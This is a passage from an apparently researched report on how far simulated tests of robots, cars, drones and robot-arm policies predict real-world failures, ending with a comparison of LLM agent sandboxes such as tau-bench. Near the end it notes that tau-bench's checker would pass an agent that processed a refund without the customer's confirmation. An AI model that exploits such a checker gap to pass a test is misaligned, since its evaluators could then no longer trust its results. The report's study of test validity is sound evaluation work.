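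The downhill speeding was easier to recognise as spurious than the late stops. The researchers explained the speeding before the main tests began, by looking at what the simulator left out. They suspected that a timing fault in the robot caused the late stops, and only traced the delay to the simulation scripts in later analysis. The delay came from a bug in those scripts rather than from low fidelity, and a more detailed simulator has more code in which such bugs can occur.

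The bug in the scripts affected 14 of the 192 failing runs, or 7%, and some of those runs had also failed for other reasons. The share of all failures that were spurious may be higher, because the researchers reviewed only a few examples with Naïo and acknowledge that some of the other failures could have unknown causes. The rough virtual ground also made the robot lose its row more often than it would in a real field. I3 is a real issue, but some of the simulated collisions it caused might never have happened outside the simulator.

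### What a sample of five field issues can support

The Oz study covers only one robot, but that is enough to show that a crude simulator can reveal serious, previously unknown faults, including some that field tests miss. The study also shows that simulation can be useful without accurate wheel physics, since only one of the five field issues, I6, clearly required it.

This evidence is not enough to establish a catch rate for other robots, or even a precise one for Oz. If the five field issues were a random sample of all the issues Oz would have in use, catching 3 of them would be compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Finding 2 spurious issues out of 6 would be compatible with a true spurious rate from 4% to 78%. These standard 95% intervals account only for chance. The issues were not a random sample, because a few hours of field testing mostly reveal the common ones.

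The field results are also an imperfect standard. The operators did not measure how much space the robot used when turning, so I2 may have happened without anyone noticing. Of the six issues that Naïo confirmed as real, the field sessions found five and simulation found four. Both may have missed others.

The catch rate is also uncertain because Naïo patched the software between sessions. Only I1 and I5 appeared in the first session, though the company later judged that the other field issues had been present from the start. If a patch introduced I4 or I6 after the version that LAAS simulated, the simulated tests could not have found that issue, and excluding it would raise the catch rate.

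The study cannot count false clearances, because the 80 virtual fields were not copies of the real ones. It also cannot show whether simulation predicts how often Oz fails. The failure rate in simulation was 48%, but the field rate is unknown because operators recorded failures and the paper does not give the number of missions. U-turn problems accounted for 75% of failing runs in simulation and 65% of failures in the field, but this similarity may be partly luck. Rows in real fields are usually longer than 100 metres, so a robot in a 10-metre virtual row reaches a U-turn about ten times as often for the same distance driven.

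The Oz issues also suggest that the histories of fixes used in the Mana and ArduPilot studies leave out many issues. When the paper appeared, Naïo had changed the code for only three of the six real issues (I1, I4 and I6). It dealt with I2 by telling users to leave more room for turns, was still looking for a better method for I3 and considered I5 too minor to fix. A history of fixes would therefore have included only three issues, and simulation had caught just one of them. Simulation caught more of the other three. These numbers are far too small to show a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that fixed bugs are always the ones that simulation finds most easily.

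After the study, Naïo replaced the Gazebo simulator with a much lighter one of its own and began to test new software on a varied set of fields. The Gazebo simulator had been hard to maintain, and an update to the platform broke it just before Robert's visit. LAAS later developed its field generator into a general tool, and *Integration of Test Generation Into Simulation-Based Platforms* (2022) describes the tool's use on a Naïo robot and on a system that monitors a road crossing.

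## How often are simulated failures of cars and drones false alarms?

The Oz study could only compare lists of issues, because its virtual fields were not copies of real ones. Two studies of cars came closer to a paired test. Each rebuilt a real track in a simulator, ran a set of cases there and repeated them on a physical vehicle. Between 9% and 38% of the simulated failures did not recur on the vehicle, depending on the study and the kind of test. Some of those failures may have been absent only by chance, so these figures don't measure the share of simulated failures that were false alarms.

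### A full-size car on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program. In the scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and walks on. A test generator varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping and how long they hesitated. A run counted as a failure if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian.

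About 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases, or roughly 26, failed. The researchers tested two of the failed cases and five that had passed at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. A dummy on a motorised platform served as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with settings close to those of unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
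| Safe, with settings far from those of unsafe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Track results matched the simulation in 5 of the 8 runs of unsafe cases (62.5%) and 14 of the 15 runs of safe cases (93.3%). These are shares of runs, although the paper presents them as shares of test cases. Counted by case, the simulator did better on failures and worse on passes. Neither of the unsafe cases was a false alarm, since both failed at least twice on the track. One of the five safe cases was a false clearance because it produced a near miss.

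The three safe track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were probably due more to the track setup than to the simulator. The platform could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so a person started it by hand when a timer ran out. In four runs of one case, the car came within 2.06, 2.24, 4.02 and 6.19 metres of the dummy, and the first run ended in a collision.

Eight runs is also a very small sample. Even if the runs were independent, 5 out of 8 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 24% to 91%, and they are not independent because they repeat only two cases. The researchers chose both cases from the main cluster of simulated failures, partly because their equipment could not easily reproduce the others. More runs would have taken a lot of work, since setting up took about eight people half a day and around 25 runs took another half day.

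A car that fails the same test in simulation and on the track may have failed for different reasons. The researchers replayed their recordings of the six unsafe track runs to find the causes. They blamed four on the planning software, which kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and trying to pass. In the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the remaining run, it had wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The paper does not give a comparable analysis of the simulated failures.

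### A small car with altered camera images

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran far more cases by using a much smaller vehicle, a 1:16 scale Donkey Car built from an open-source design. The car followed an 11-metre track in a laboratory. They tested three neural networks that each steered it from camera images. All three could drive 50 laps without leaving the track, both in simulation and in the laboratory.

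The researchers tried to make the networks fail by altering the camera images while the car drove. They used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and artificial fog, at five strengths. They also tried adversarial attacks, which add a pattern calculated to push the steering to one side. The car drove one lap in simulation and one on the real track for each of the 321 combinations of network and alteration.

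| Alteration | Failed in simulation | Of these, passed on the real car | Passed in simulation | Of these, failed on the real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption (285 cases) | 199 | 18 (9%) | 86 | 25 (29%) |
| Adversarial attack (36 cases) | 32 | 10 (31%) | 4 | 0 |

These counts combine two of the paper's results, which differ by a case or two, so the percentages for corruption could be off by about one percentage point. The paper's main figure is that nearly 60% of cases gave the same result in simulation and in the real world. This comparison is stricter because it uses a severity score that depends partly on where the car left the track, so two failed laps count as a mismatch if the car failed at different bends. If only passing and failing matter, the results agree in 85% of the corruption cases.

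For corrupted images, false clearances were a bigger problem than false alarms. But false alarms were rare partly because the tests were hard. The real car failed 206 of the 285 corruption cases (72%), so even if a simulator had failed cases at random, about 72% of its failures would have matched real ones. A failure in simulation raised the chance of a real failure from 72% to 91%, and a pass lowered it to 29%.

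Under adversarial attacks, by contrast, the simulator missed none of the real failures but produced 10 that did not recur on the real car. Eight of those 10 involved one network, Chauffeur, which failed under 8 of its 12 attacks in simulation and under none on the real car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that clean, predictable simulated images are easier to attack than noisy real ones.

The study is imperfect as a paired test because the simulator and the car ran different versions of each network. The versions had the same design, but the researchers trained one on simulated images and the other on real images, so some of the mismatches may come from the training rather than from the simulator. Chance could explain others, since there was only one lap on each side.

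### Drone tests and their missing flights

Drone researchers have tried to make simulated tests more realistic by starting from real flights. Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella introduced Surrealist, the search program that ANYbotics later used for its inspection robot, in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2023) because the scenarios in software-in-the-loop tests may not resemble those a drone meets in the field. Surrealist takes the log of a real flight and searches for simulated tests close to it. The same researchers' *Simulation-based Testing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Aerialist* (2024) reports that building tests from flight logs made them more realistic and representative. This reduces the risk of testing situations that no drone would meet, but a drone may still behave differently in a realistic simulated scene than in the real one, so only a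 flight through the same obstacles can show whether a simulated failure is real.

Other drone studies use a second simulator as the final check. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, wanted to find dangerous obstacle layouts without spending several minutes on each simulated flight. Their method has three steps:

1. A generator places two tall obstacles at an angle that should force the drone into an S-shaped path.
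2. A simple simulator runs the drone's real path planner but leaves out the flight controller and most of the physics. It assumes, for example, that the drone flies in straight lines at up to 3 metres per second. This makes it about ten times faster than the detailed simulator.
3. If the simple simulator predicts that the drone will pass too close to an obstacle, the detailed PX4 simulator runs the same test. A flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

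The detailed simulator filters out the simple simulator's false alarms only if they do not recur in the detailed simulator. It never runs the layouts that the simple simulator passes, so it cannot catch failures that the simple simulator misses. The method won two drone-testing competitions in 2025, but those competitions reward finding failures in the PX4 simulator, not in real flight.

*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) also measures success within simulation. With a model that predicts a test's outcome before the simulator runs it, the share of generated tests that turned out to be critical rose from about 10% to 42%. This saves simulation time, but a generator that finds more simulated failures may also find more of the simulator's mistakes.

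Field results are scarce for robots in general, not just drones. Of the robot-testing papers that Chur and colleagues reviewed, 43 dealt mainly with simulation testing and 13 with real-world testing.

### When two simulators disagree

A second simulator costs much less than a test track, so several researchers have compared simulators with each other. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compared two commercial car simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by using each to test PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. A scenario counted as a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian whom PeVi had not detected.

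The researchers built nearly identical scenes in the two simulators, with a straight road, no buildings and one pedestrian. A search program then looked for dangerous scenarios and produced 400 from each simulator. Finally, the researchers ran every scenario in the other simulator.

| Scenarios found in | Safety violations | Still violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
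| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi detected the pedestrian. In both simulators, PeVi failed in every scenario in which the car drove at 72 km/h or more.

No physical car took part in the comparison, so the 34% doesn't measure how many PreScan failures were real. The 151 scenarios that failed only in PreScan would be false alarms if a real car behaved as Pro-SiVIC predicts, but real failures that Pro-SiVIC missed if the car behaved as PreScan predicts. At least one simulator was wrong about each of these scenarios, but the comparison doesn't show which. The 78 violations found in both simulators could also be false alarms, since both simulators could be wrong in the same way.

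An unchanged test can also pass on one run and fail on another in the same simulator. Testers call such tests flaky. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) reports that Amini and colleagues examined two widely used open-source driving simulators in five test set-ups and found that flaky tests were common enough to affect the results of randomised test generators.

Estimates of flakiness vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of simulated driving tests were flaky, depending on how failure was defined. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which a third of the scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator, were potentially flaky.

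A flaky failure in simulation may still be real, because real vehicles also behave differently from run to run. The study that reported the 1% to 5% figure excluded flaky tests. This is reasonable when building a clean dataset, but it risks discarding real faults. The track case that ended in a collision failed in only two of its four runs. If it had varied as much in simulation, a rule against flaky tests would have removed it.

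### Five causes of false alarms

The studies of cars and robots point to five causes of spurious failures: wrong physics, bugs in the simulator, unrealistic test inputs, oracle errors and random variation. None of the car studies traced each unconfirmed failure to its cause, so they don't show which cause is most common.

Physics errors include errors in modelling sensors and motion. One confirmed example is the missing motor braking that made the simulated Oz robot speed downhill. Fremont and colleagues measured a similar error in their simulated car's path. They re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the pedestrian's actual timing from each run. On a measure that averages differences in position and timing, the simulated paths differed from the real ones by 0.9 to 1.4, but from one another by only 0.2 to 0.4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly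 because the simulator modelled a slight uphill slope inaccurately.

Bugs in the simulator or the software around it can cause failures even if the physics is right, as the faulty scripts did in the Oz study. Borg and colleagues found that PeVi missed about 20% of the messages from Pro-SiVIC because it could not read them fast enough. They ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times, used the most common result, and concluded that the lost messages had not affected their findings. A tester who had not measured the loss might have blamed PeVi for reacting late.

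Unrealistic inputs are harder to detect, because the failures they cause can recur on a real vehicle. The Donkey Car networks drove 50 laps without a failure on normal images but failed 199 of 285 simulated laps on corrupted ones. Most of those failures recurred on the real car because the researchers corrupted its images in the same way. Replaying the test does not show whether a camera would ever produce such images.

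The 2.5-metre limit in the track study shows how an oracle can raise a false alarm. The distance is measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side, so a pedestrian standing 1.5 metres from the side would break the limit. The researchers judged by eye that some of the runs that broke it were not near-collisions. One run broke it by only 6 centimetres, so with a limit of 2.4 metres, 4 of the 8 runs would have counted as unsafe instead of 5.

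Random variation can come from the simulator or from the software under test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists three sources within simulators: physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel. Fremont and colleagues simulated each track run five times with identical settings, and the paths differed. Because the simulator itself was deterministic, they attributed the differences to Apollo or to its connection with the simulator.

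### Filtering by agreement

If two simulators make different mistakes, a failure that appears in both is more likely to be real. Biagiola and colleagues tested this idea with BeamNG, which models a car as masses joined by springs, and Udacity, which treats it as a rigid body. They used the same three designs of driving network as the Donkey Car study. Their method works as follows:

1. A search program generates difficult roads in each simulator.
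2. Each simulator also runs the roads generated in the other.
3. The program groups similar roads by features such as the number of bends and the sharpest curve.
4. For each group, it multiplies the failure rates from the two simulators. If the car fails on half of the roads in each, the combined score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it never fails in one simulator, the score is zero.

On one group of roads with three bends, a network failed in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the combined score was zero. The network also passed on those roads in the reference test, so the filter had removed a false alarm.

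The researchers compared the predictions in six cases, using two versions of each network. They scored each predictor from 0 to 1, with higher scores for finding more of the failing groups and raising fewer false alarms. The combined predictor narrowly beat both individual simulators in four of the six cases. Compared with the better simulator, its largest gain was from 0.586 to 0.641, and its largest loss was from 0.774 to 0.742. It beat the worse simulator in all six cases, which may be the more useful result because a developer without field data does not know which simulator is worse.

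The reference test was also a simulation, run in the Donkey Car's digital twin (a simulator built to copy a specific vehicle). Biagiola and colleagues justify using the twin on the grounds that the networks' steering angles have the same distribution there as on the real car. Stocco and colleagues found the same match but warned against relying on it, because the car's position on the road still differed between the two. In their experiments with corrupted images, 29% of the tests that passed in the twin failed on the real car. The filter's success at predicting the twin's results is therefore only indirect evidence that it would predict real failures.

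Keeping only the failures that occur in two simulators can discard real failures along with spurious ones. Suppose one simulator produces 100 failures, of which 60 are real and 40 spurious, and a second reproduces 48 of the real failures and 10 of the spurious ones. Keeping only the 58 shared failures lowers the spurious share from 40% to 17%, but it also discards 12 real failures. These tend to depend on something only the first simulator models well, such as a tyre losing grip or a sensor picking up glare. In the PeVi study, the same rule would have discarded 151 of the 229 PreScan violations, and nobody knows how many of those were real.

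Requiring two simulators to agree on a failure removes only some kinds of false alarm. It works best against physics errors and bugs peculiar to one simulator, and it can reduce the effect of random variation. It does not help with unrealistic inputs or a faulty oracle if both simulators share them. A developer can lose fewer real failures by ranking failures instead of discarding them, testing those on which the simulators agree first and keeping the rest for later.

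The filter also cannot recover a failure that both simulators miss. To find such failures, Stocco and colleagues measured how uncertain each network was during its simulated laps. They had the network predict the steering angle many times for the same image, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and used the variation in its predictions as the measure of uncertainty. Repeating on the real car only the 42 simulated passes with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 hidden failures. The other four were among the remaining 44 passes, and in each of them the car left the track and could not return.

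## Does a more realistic simulator predict better?

A more realistic simulator can expose failures that a crude one misses, but only if it models the conditions that cause them. A logic error such as the ArduPilot arming bug appears even under crude physics. Oz's skid, however, would appear only in a simulator that models wheel friction, and its double-counting of a stake only in one that reproduces flawed camera images.

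A simulator can be more or less realistic in how objects move and touch, how the scene looks, how the robot's joints respond to commands, and what the scene contains. Improving one of these helps predict only the faults that depend on it.

### Robots whose behaviour is learned

Many newer robots, especially arms that pick up and move objects, are controlled by a neural network called a policy. It turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. If a robot keeps dropping cups, engineers train another version of the policy, because there is no faulty line of code to find and fix. They then need to know whether the new version is better.

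Researchers therefore ask whether the version that does best in simulation also does best on the real robot, and whether its simulated success rate matches the real one. They measure performance in both settings, but most compare averages rather than individual failures, so their studies do not produce a catch rate.

### Two measures of agreement

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. Suppose researchers test N policies, and policy i has a success rate of sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality. With s̄ and r̄ as the averages over all the policies, the SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

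SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success is 1 if the policies lie on a rising straight line when one is plotted against the other, and close to 0 if the two have no linear relation.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, saw two drawbacks. A developer who wants to pick the best policy needs the right order, not a straight line. The correlation can also change drastically because of small, random differences when the policies are about equally good. They added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which penalises a wrong order by how much it matters in reality:

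1. For each pair of policies, the violation V(i, j) is |rᵢ − rⱼ| if the simulator puts the two in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.
2. For each policy, keep the largest violation that involves it.
3. Average these over all the policies: MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

The best possible value is 0. In this invented example, two simulators each try to predict the success of three policies.

| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
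|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Policy B | 70% | 65% | 10% |
| Policy C | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| SRCC | | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| MMRV | | 0.07 | 0.33 |

Simulator X reverses the order of A and B, which differ by only 10 points in reality. The largest violations are 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, so its MMRV is their average, 0.07. Simulator Y reverses the order of B and C, which differ by 50 points, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.50 + 0.50)/3 = 0.33. A rank correlation that ignores the size of the differences would give both simulators 0.5.

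Neither the SRCC nor the MMRV measures whether the predicted success rates are accurate. Simulator X's predictions are 5 to 20 points too low for every policy, and halving them all would not change either measure.

### Sliding along the walls

Kadian and colleagues applied their measure to nine navigation policies for LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. They set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room, scanned the room in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator used in a 2019 research competition. They ran each policy 45 times in the simulator and 45 times in the room, and the real runs took 40.5 hours.

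With settings close to the competition's, the SRCC for success was only 0.18. Nearly every policy reached its goal almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. For a score that also rewards short routes, the SRCC was 0.60.

One reason was that a simulated robot slid along a wall when it hit one, while the real robot stopped. Some policies had learned through trial and error to use the slide as a shortcut. Habitat measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line cut through a wall, so a measured route could be shorter than the shortest possible one. One policy trained with sliding had a route score of 0.80 in simulation but 0.61 in the room. When the researchers turned sliding off, its simulated score fell to 0.64.

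They then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised the SRCC to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score. It also reduced the number of policy pairs in the wrong order by route score from 9 to 5 out of 36. These gains may be too optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and real runs that they used to measure the gains.

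The simulator predicted best when its robot moved without random error, even though real robots move imprecisely. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their error model, which came from another project, did not match conditions in their room. Adding a realistic feature can therefore make predictions worse if its numbers are wrong.

### Which kinds of realism matter for robot arms

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of common test set-ups for robot arms, aiming for just enough realism to compare policies. They placed the simulated robot and objects in front of a photograph of the real background, recoloured them to match real images, and tuned the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded movements. After checking the result in about 1,500 runs, they changed parts of the simulator to see which mattered.

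| Task | Version of the simulator | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a drink can | Tuned joints | 0.031 |
| | Two versions with badly tuned joints | 0.070 and 0.100 |
| | Can weight from 10 to 80 grams, gripper friction varied eightfold | 0.031 throughout |
| Open or close a drawer | No matching of appearance | 0.087 |
| | Background and drawer matched, robot unmatched | 0.142 |
| | Background, drawer and robot matched | 0.050 |

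Changing the can's weight or the gripper's friction hardly affected how the policies compared, although changes to physical properties moved individual success rates by up to 15%. Appearance mattered more, and matching only part of the real scene's appearance made the ranking worse than matching none of it. Li and colleagues suspect that policies do badly when parts of a scene look inconsistent. The drawer figures come from only three policies, so one or two reversals in the ranking account for all the differences.

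Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, separated appearance from physics more directly by testing one policy on three tasks with either the images or the movements simulated, but not both. Performance did not drop when only the movements were simulated, but it fell by about 25% when only the images were. Their tasks mostly involved rigid objects such as blocks and cups. Physics probably matters more for folding cloth, and they warn that soft objects and complex contact are still hard to simulate.

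Simulation can reveal that a policy is too sensitive to how a scene looks. In SIMPLER, the policy Octo-Base picked up a can in 0% to 29% of runs, depending on the colour of the simulated arm. When Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's real success rate fell from 29% to 0%. The rate for RT-1-X, which had been less sensitive in simulation, fell from 76% to 52%.

The same sensitivity makes a simulator's accuracy depend on the policy under test, so a simulator that worked for earlier policies may still be wrong about a new one. *AutoEval* (2025), a later comparison with real trials, found that SIMPLER matched reality well in some cases, but the policy Open-π0 did very poorly at moving an eggplant to a sink in SIMPLER and often succeeded on the real robot.

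### Scenes rebuilt from video

Older benchmarks use scenes that people design by hand, and their scores can be uninformative. Jain and colleagues found that nearly all the policies they tested scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, although some did well and others badly on real robots. An earlier study, *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), found a correlation of −0.475 between a general benchmark and real results. The correlation rose to 0.895 when the simulation copied the real set-up.

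With PolaRiS, researchers can now make such a copy in less than an hour, with under 20 minutes of human work. The user films a place for two to five minutes. Software then turns the video into a large set of small coloured discs, a method known as Gaussian splatting, from which a computer can draw the scene from any angle. The software also produces a solid surface so that a physics simulator can calculate contacts. Finally, the user adds the robot, the objects and a rule for success.

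Jain and colleagues compared at least four policies on six tasks, with 20 real runs and 50 simulated runs per policy and task. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 for the worst task, but it was too low to rank the policies until the researchers trained each one further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. A developer who puts the original policy on a robot has therefore tested a slightly different system in simulation.

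### Scenes generated by a video model

A learned world model replaces the physics simulator with a neural network trained on video, so nobody has to model the objects or write down the laws of motion. The network receives the current camera images and the robot's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. The policy reacts to these images with new movements, which are fed back into the network.

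*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested eight policies on five tasks this way, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Including further tests in altered scenes, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials. The world model ranked the eight policies accurately. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt the best policy's performance most, a changed background less, and stray toys on the table least. Across these conditions, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86.

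Other recent work reports equally high correlations. *DREAM* (2026) used reconstructed scenes, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) used a large simulated benchmark, and *PlayWorld* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used learned world models.

| Study | Simulator | Comparison with real runs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Reconstructed scenes | At least 4 policies, 6 tasks, 20 real runs per policy and task | 0.90 on average |
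| *DREAM* | Reconstructed scenes | 3 policies, 2 tasks | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *MolmoSpaces* | Simulated benchmark | Picking up objects, 752 real runs from another project | 0.96 |
| *PlayWorld* | World model | 20 real runs per policy | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | World model | 3 policies, 4 tasks | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | World model | 6 policies, 90 real sessions each | 0.98 |

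The last of these was an easier test than the others. Its world model received the whole sequence of movements in advance, so the policy never had to react to a generated image. A language model judged success from the resulting videos.

World models do not always work well. Jain and colleagues tried Ctrl-World, an openly available world model, and found that it often generated false outcomes when the robot touched an object. Its MMRV was 0.22.

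Correlations from a handful of policies are also weak evidence. A simulator that ordered three policies at random would be right one time in six. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) describes a more careful check, though with only four policies. The person who ran the 250 real trials did not know the simulated results, which rules out one source of bias, and the real and simulated results still agreed closely. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that simulation matched the real order in 8 of 9 comparisons, but distinguishes this agreement from statistical evidence that the policies differ.

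Including very bad policies makes a high correlation easier to reach. In SIMPLER's can task, the correlation over six policies was 0.98, but one of the six had barely begun training. Recalculating from the published success rates without the two weakest policies gives a correlation of only 0.62. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that the correlation is unstable when policies have similar real success rates, as they usually do when a developer is choosing between good versions. The policy that scored highest in simulation succeeded in 64 of 75 real runs, and the best real policy in 69. That difference could easily be chance, so choosing the simulator's top policy may have lowered the real success rate only slightly or not at all.

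### Success rates that are too low or too high

Simulators that rank policies well can still get their success rates wrong. SIMPLER's predictions for the can task were 11 to 21 points too low for five policies and almost exact for the sixth. *DREAM* reports simulated rates 7 to 14 points below the real ones, with one exception, and the Gemini Robotics Team's world model also underestimated success rates. These errors differ from policy to policy, so a developer can't use a few real trials to find one correction that works for all of them.

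Many other world models instead make tasks easier than they are. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this in both of the world models it tested, comparing three policies on three tasks with five real runs of each combination. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that general video models often overestimated success, and identified failures that depend on contact as a remaining weakness.

*MiraBench* (2026) gives an example in which a robot should fail to lift a milk carton, but the world model generated a clean, convincing video of a successful lift. This is probably because its training videos showed mostly successes, so it produced the usual ending rather than the one that followed from the robot's movements.

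Before deployment, an overly optimistic simulator is more dangerous than an overly pessimistic one, because it makes engineers more likely to approve a policy that isn't ready. An overly pessimistic simulator wastes their time on spurious failures.

### Why a good ranking can miss individual failures

The SRCC and the MMRV use one average per policy, so they don't show which runs failed. Suppose three policies each attempt a task from 100 starting positions. They fail 10, 50 and 90 times in simulation, and the same number of times in reality. The SRCC is a perfect 1 and the MMRV a perfect 0. But if the simulated and real failures occur at unrelated positions, the simulator will catch on average only 1 of the 10 real failures of the best policy, which is the one the developer would deploy, and the other 9 will be false clearances.

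Robot arms are prone to such mismatches. If the gripper closes a few millimetres to one side, it may miss the object. The next camera image is then different, the policy responds differently, and the simulated and real runs diverge. The real robot also varies between attempts, which adds to the mismatch.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore warns against expecting a high correlation between single runs from the same starting position. Its remedy is to simulate 20 starts within a two-centimetre square around the real one and average the results. The average is a better estimate of how risky that part of the table is, but it does not predict which attempt will fail.

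Two matching failures can also have different causes. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should put a cloth in a basket. In the reference run, it grasps the cloth and drops it, while in the world model's version it tries to grasp the basket. Both count as failures, but the first suggests a problem with carrying out the movement and the second a problem with choosing the target, so an engineer who trusted the world model would work on the wrong problem.

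Zhang and colleagues tested seven world models. On average, the predicted frequencies of these two kinds of failure were off by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model. Even the model that best tracked success rates was poor at predicting the stage of the task at which each policy would fail. When the researchers changed scenes slightly in ways that lowered a policy's success rate, the world models understated the drop in 95% of comparisons. All these figures compare the world models with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, rather than with reality. The benchmark also includes 400 runs on a real humanoid robot.

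*PlayWorld* reports more encouraging results from a comparison with a real robot. For several policies, the predicted mix of failure types broadly matched the real mix. This still compares totals, but it would help an engineer decide what to work on first.

World models can also reveal specific faults if someone checks the results on a robot. The Gemini Robotics Team edited images of a table to add hazards, gave the policies ambiguous instructions and searched the generated videos for unsafe behaviour. They then reproduced some of that behaviour on real robots. Some of the simulated failures were therefore real, but selected examples cannot show how many others were spurious or how many hazards the search missed.

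## How does an LLM agent's sandbox compare with a robot simulator?

Unlike a robot, an LLM agent acts on other software, so its sandbox can contain some of the same programs it will use after release. For example, a shop can put a copy of its order system in a sandbox, but it can't include its customers, its bank or the rest of the internet.

An agent test has five parts, each of which can be real or simulated.

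| Part | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Code and files | A working command line and file system | Text that imitates their output |
| Tools | The shop's own order system | A small program or a language model that imitates it |
| Outside network | Live websites and payment services | Local copies, or no connection |
| User | A person | A language model that plays the customer |
| Checker | The customer's own view of the result | A program that compares records, or a language model that reads the transcript |

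Most tests mix real and simulated parts. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), the agent has a real command line, file system and browser, but the websites are local copies, so it can't post anything harmful on live ones. Tests can also combine ways of checking what the agent did. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) uses stored records to determine what the agent did to a shopping cart, and uses a language model only to judge what the records don't show, such as the quality of a reply.

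### One refund in three sandboxes

In one *τ-bench* test (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

The τ-bench shop is a **hand-written mock service**, a simple program that imitates a real one. It has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders in plain data files, and the agent has 15 tools. The test runs like this:

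1. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.
2. The agent identifies her by email address, or by name and postcode, and looks up the order.
3. It works out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, and explains that she can have only one.
4. She chooses the return. The agent has to list the details and get a "yes" before it acts.
5. The agent calls the return tool, and a short Python function changes the order's status to "return requested".
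6. The checker compares the final database with the only correct result and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64".

The function always gives the same output for the same call, and there is no payment service that could time out. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that the checker would pass an agent that returned the bottle without waiting for the customer's "yes".

Another kind of sandbox runs **real software in a container**, an isolated package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. *WebArena* (2023) describes a shop with about 90,000 products, built on the e-commerce platform Magento. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces Shopify with WooCommerce and Gmail with Poste.io. A realistic Gmail inbox would have required hundreds of Google accounts and a reset before every run.

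In such a shop, the agent handling Mei Davis's return would work with the software's real order screens or tools, error messages, and rules on stock and partial refunds. The payment service would still be fake or absent, because it lies outside the container. An agent that succeeds in WooCommerce might also fail in Shopify.

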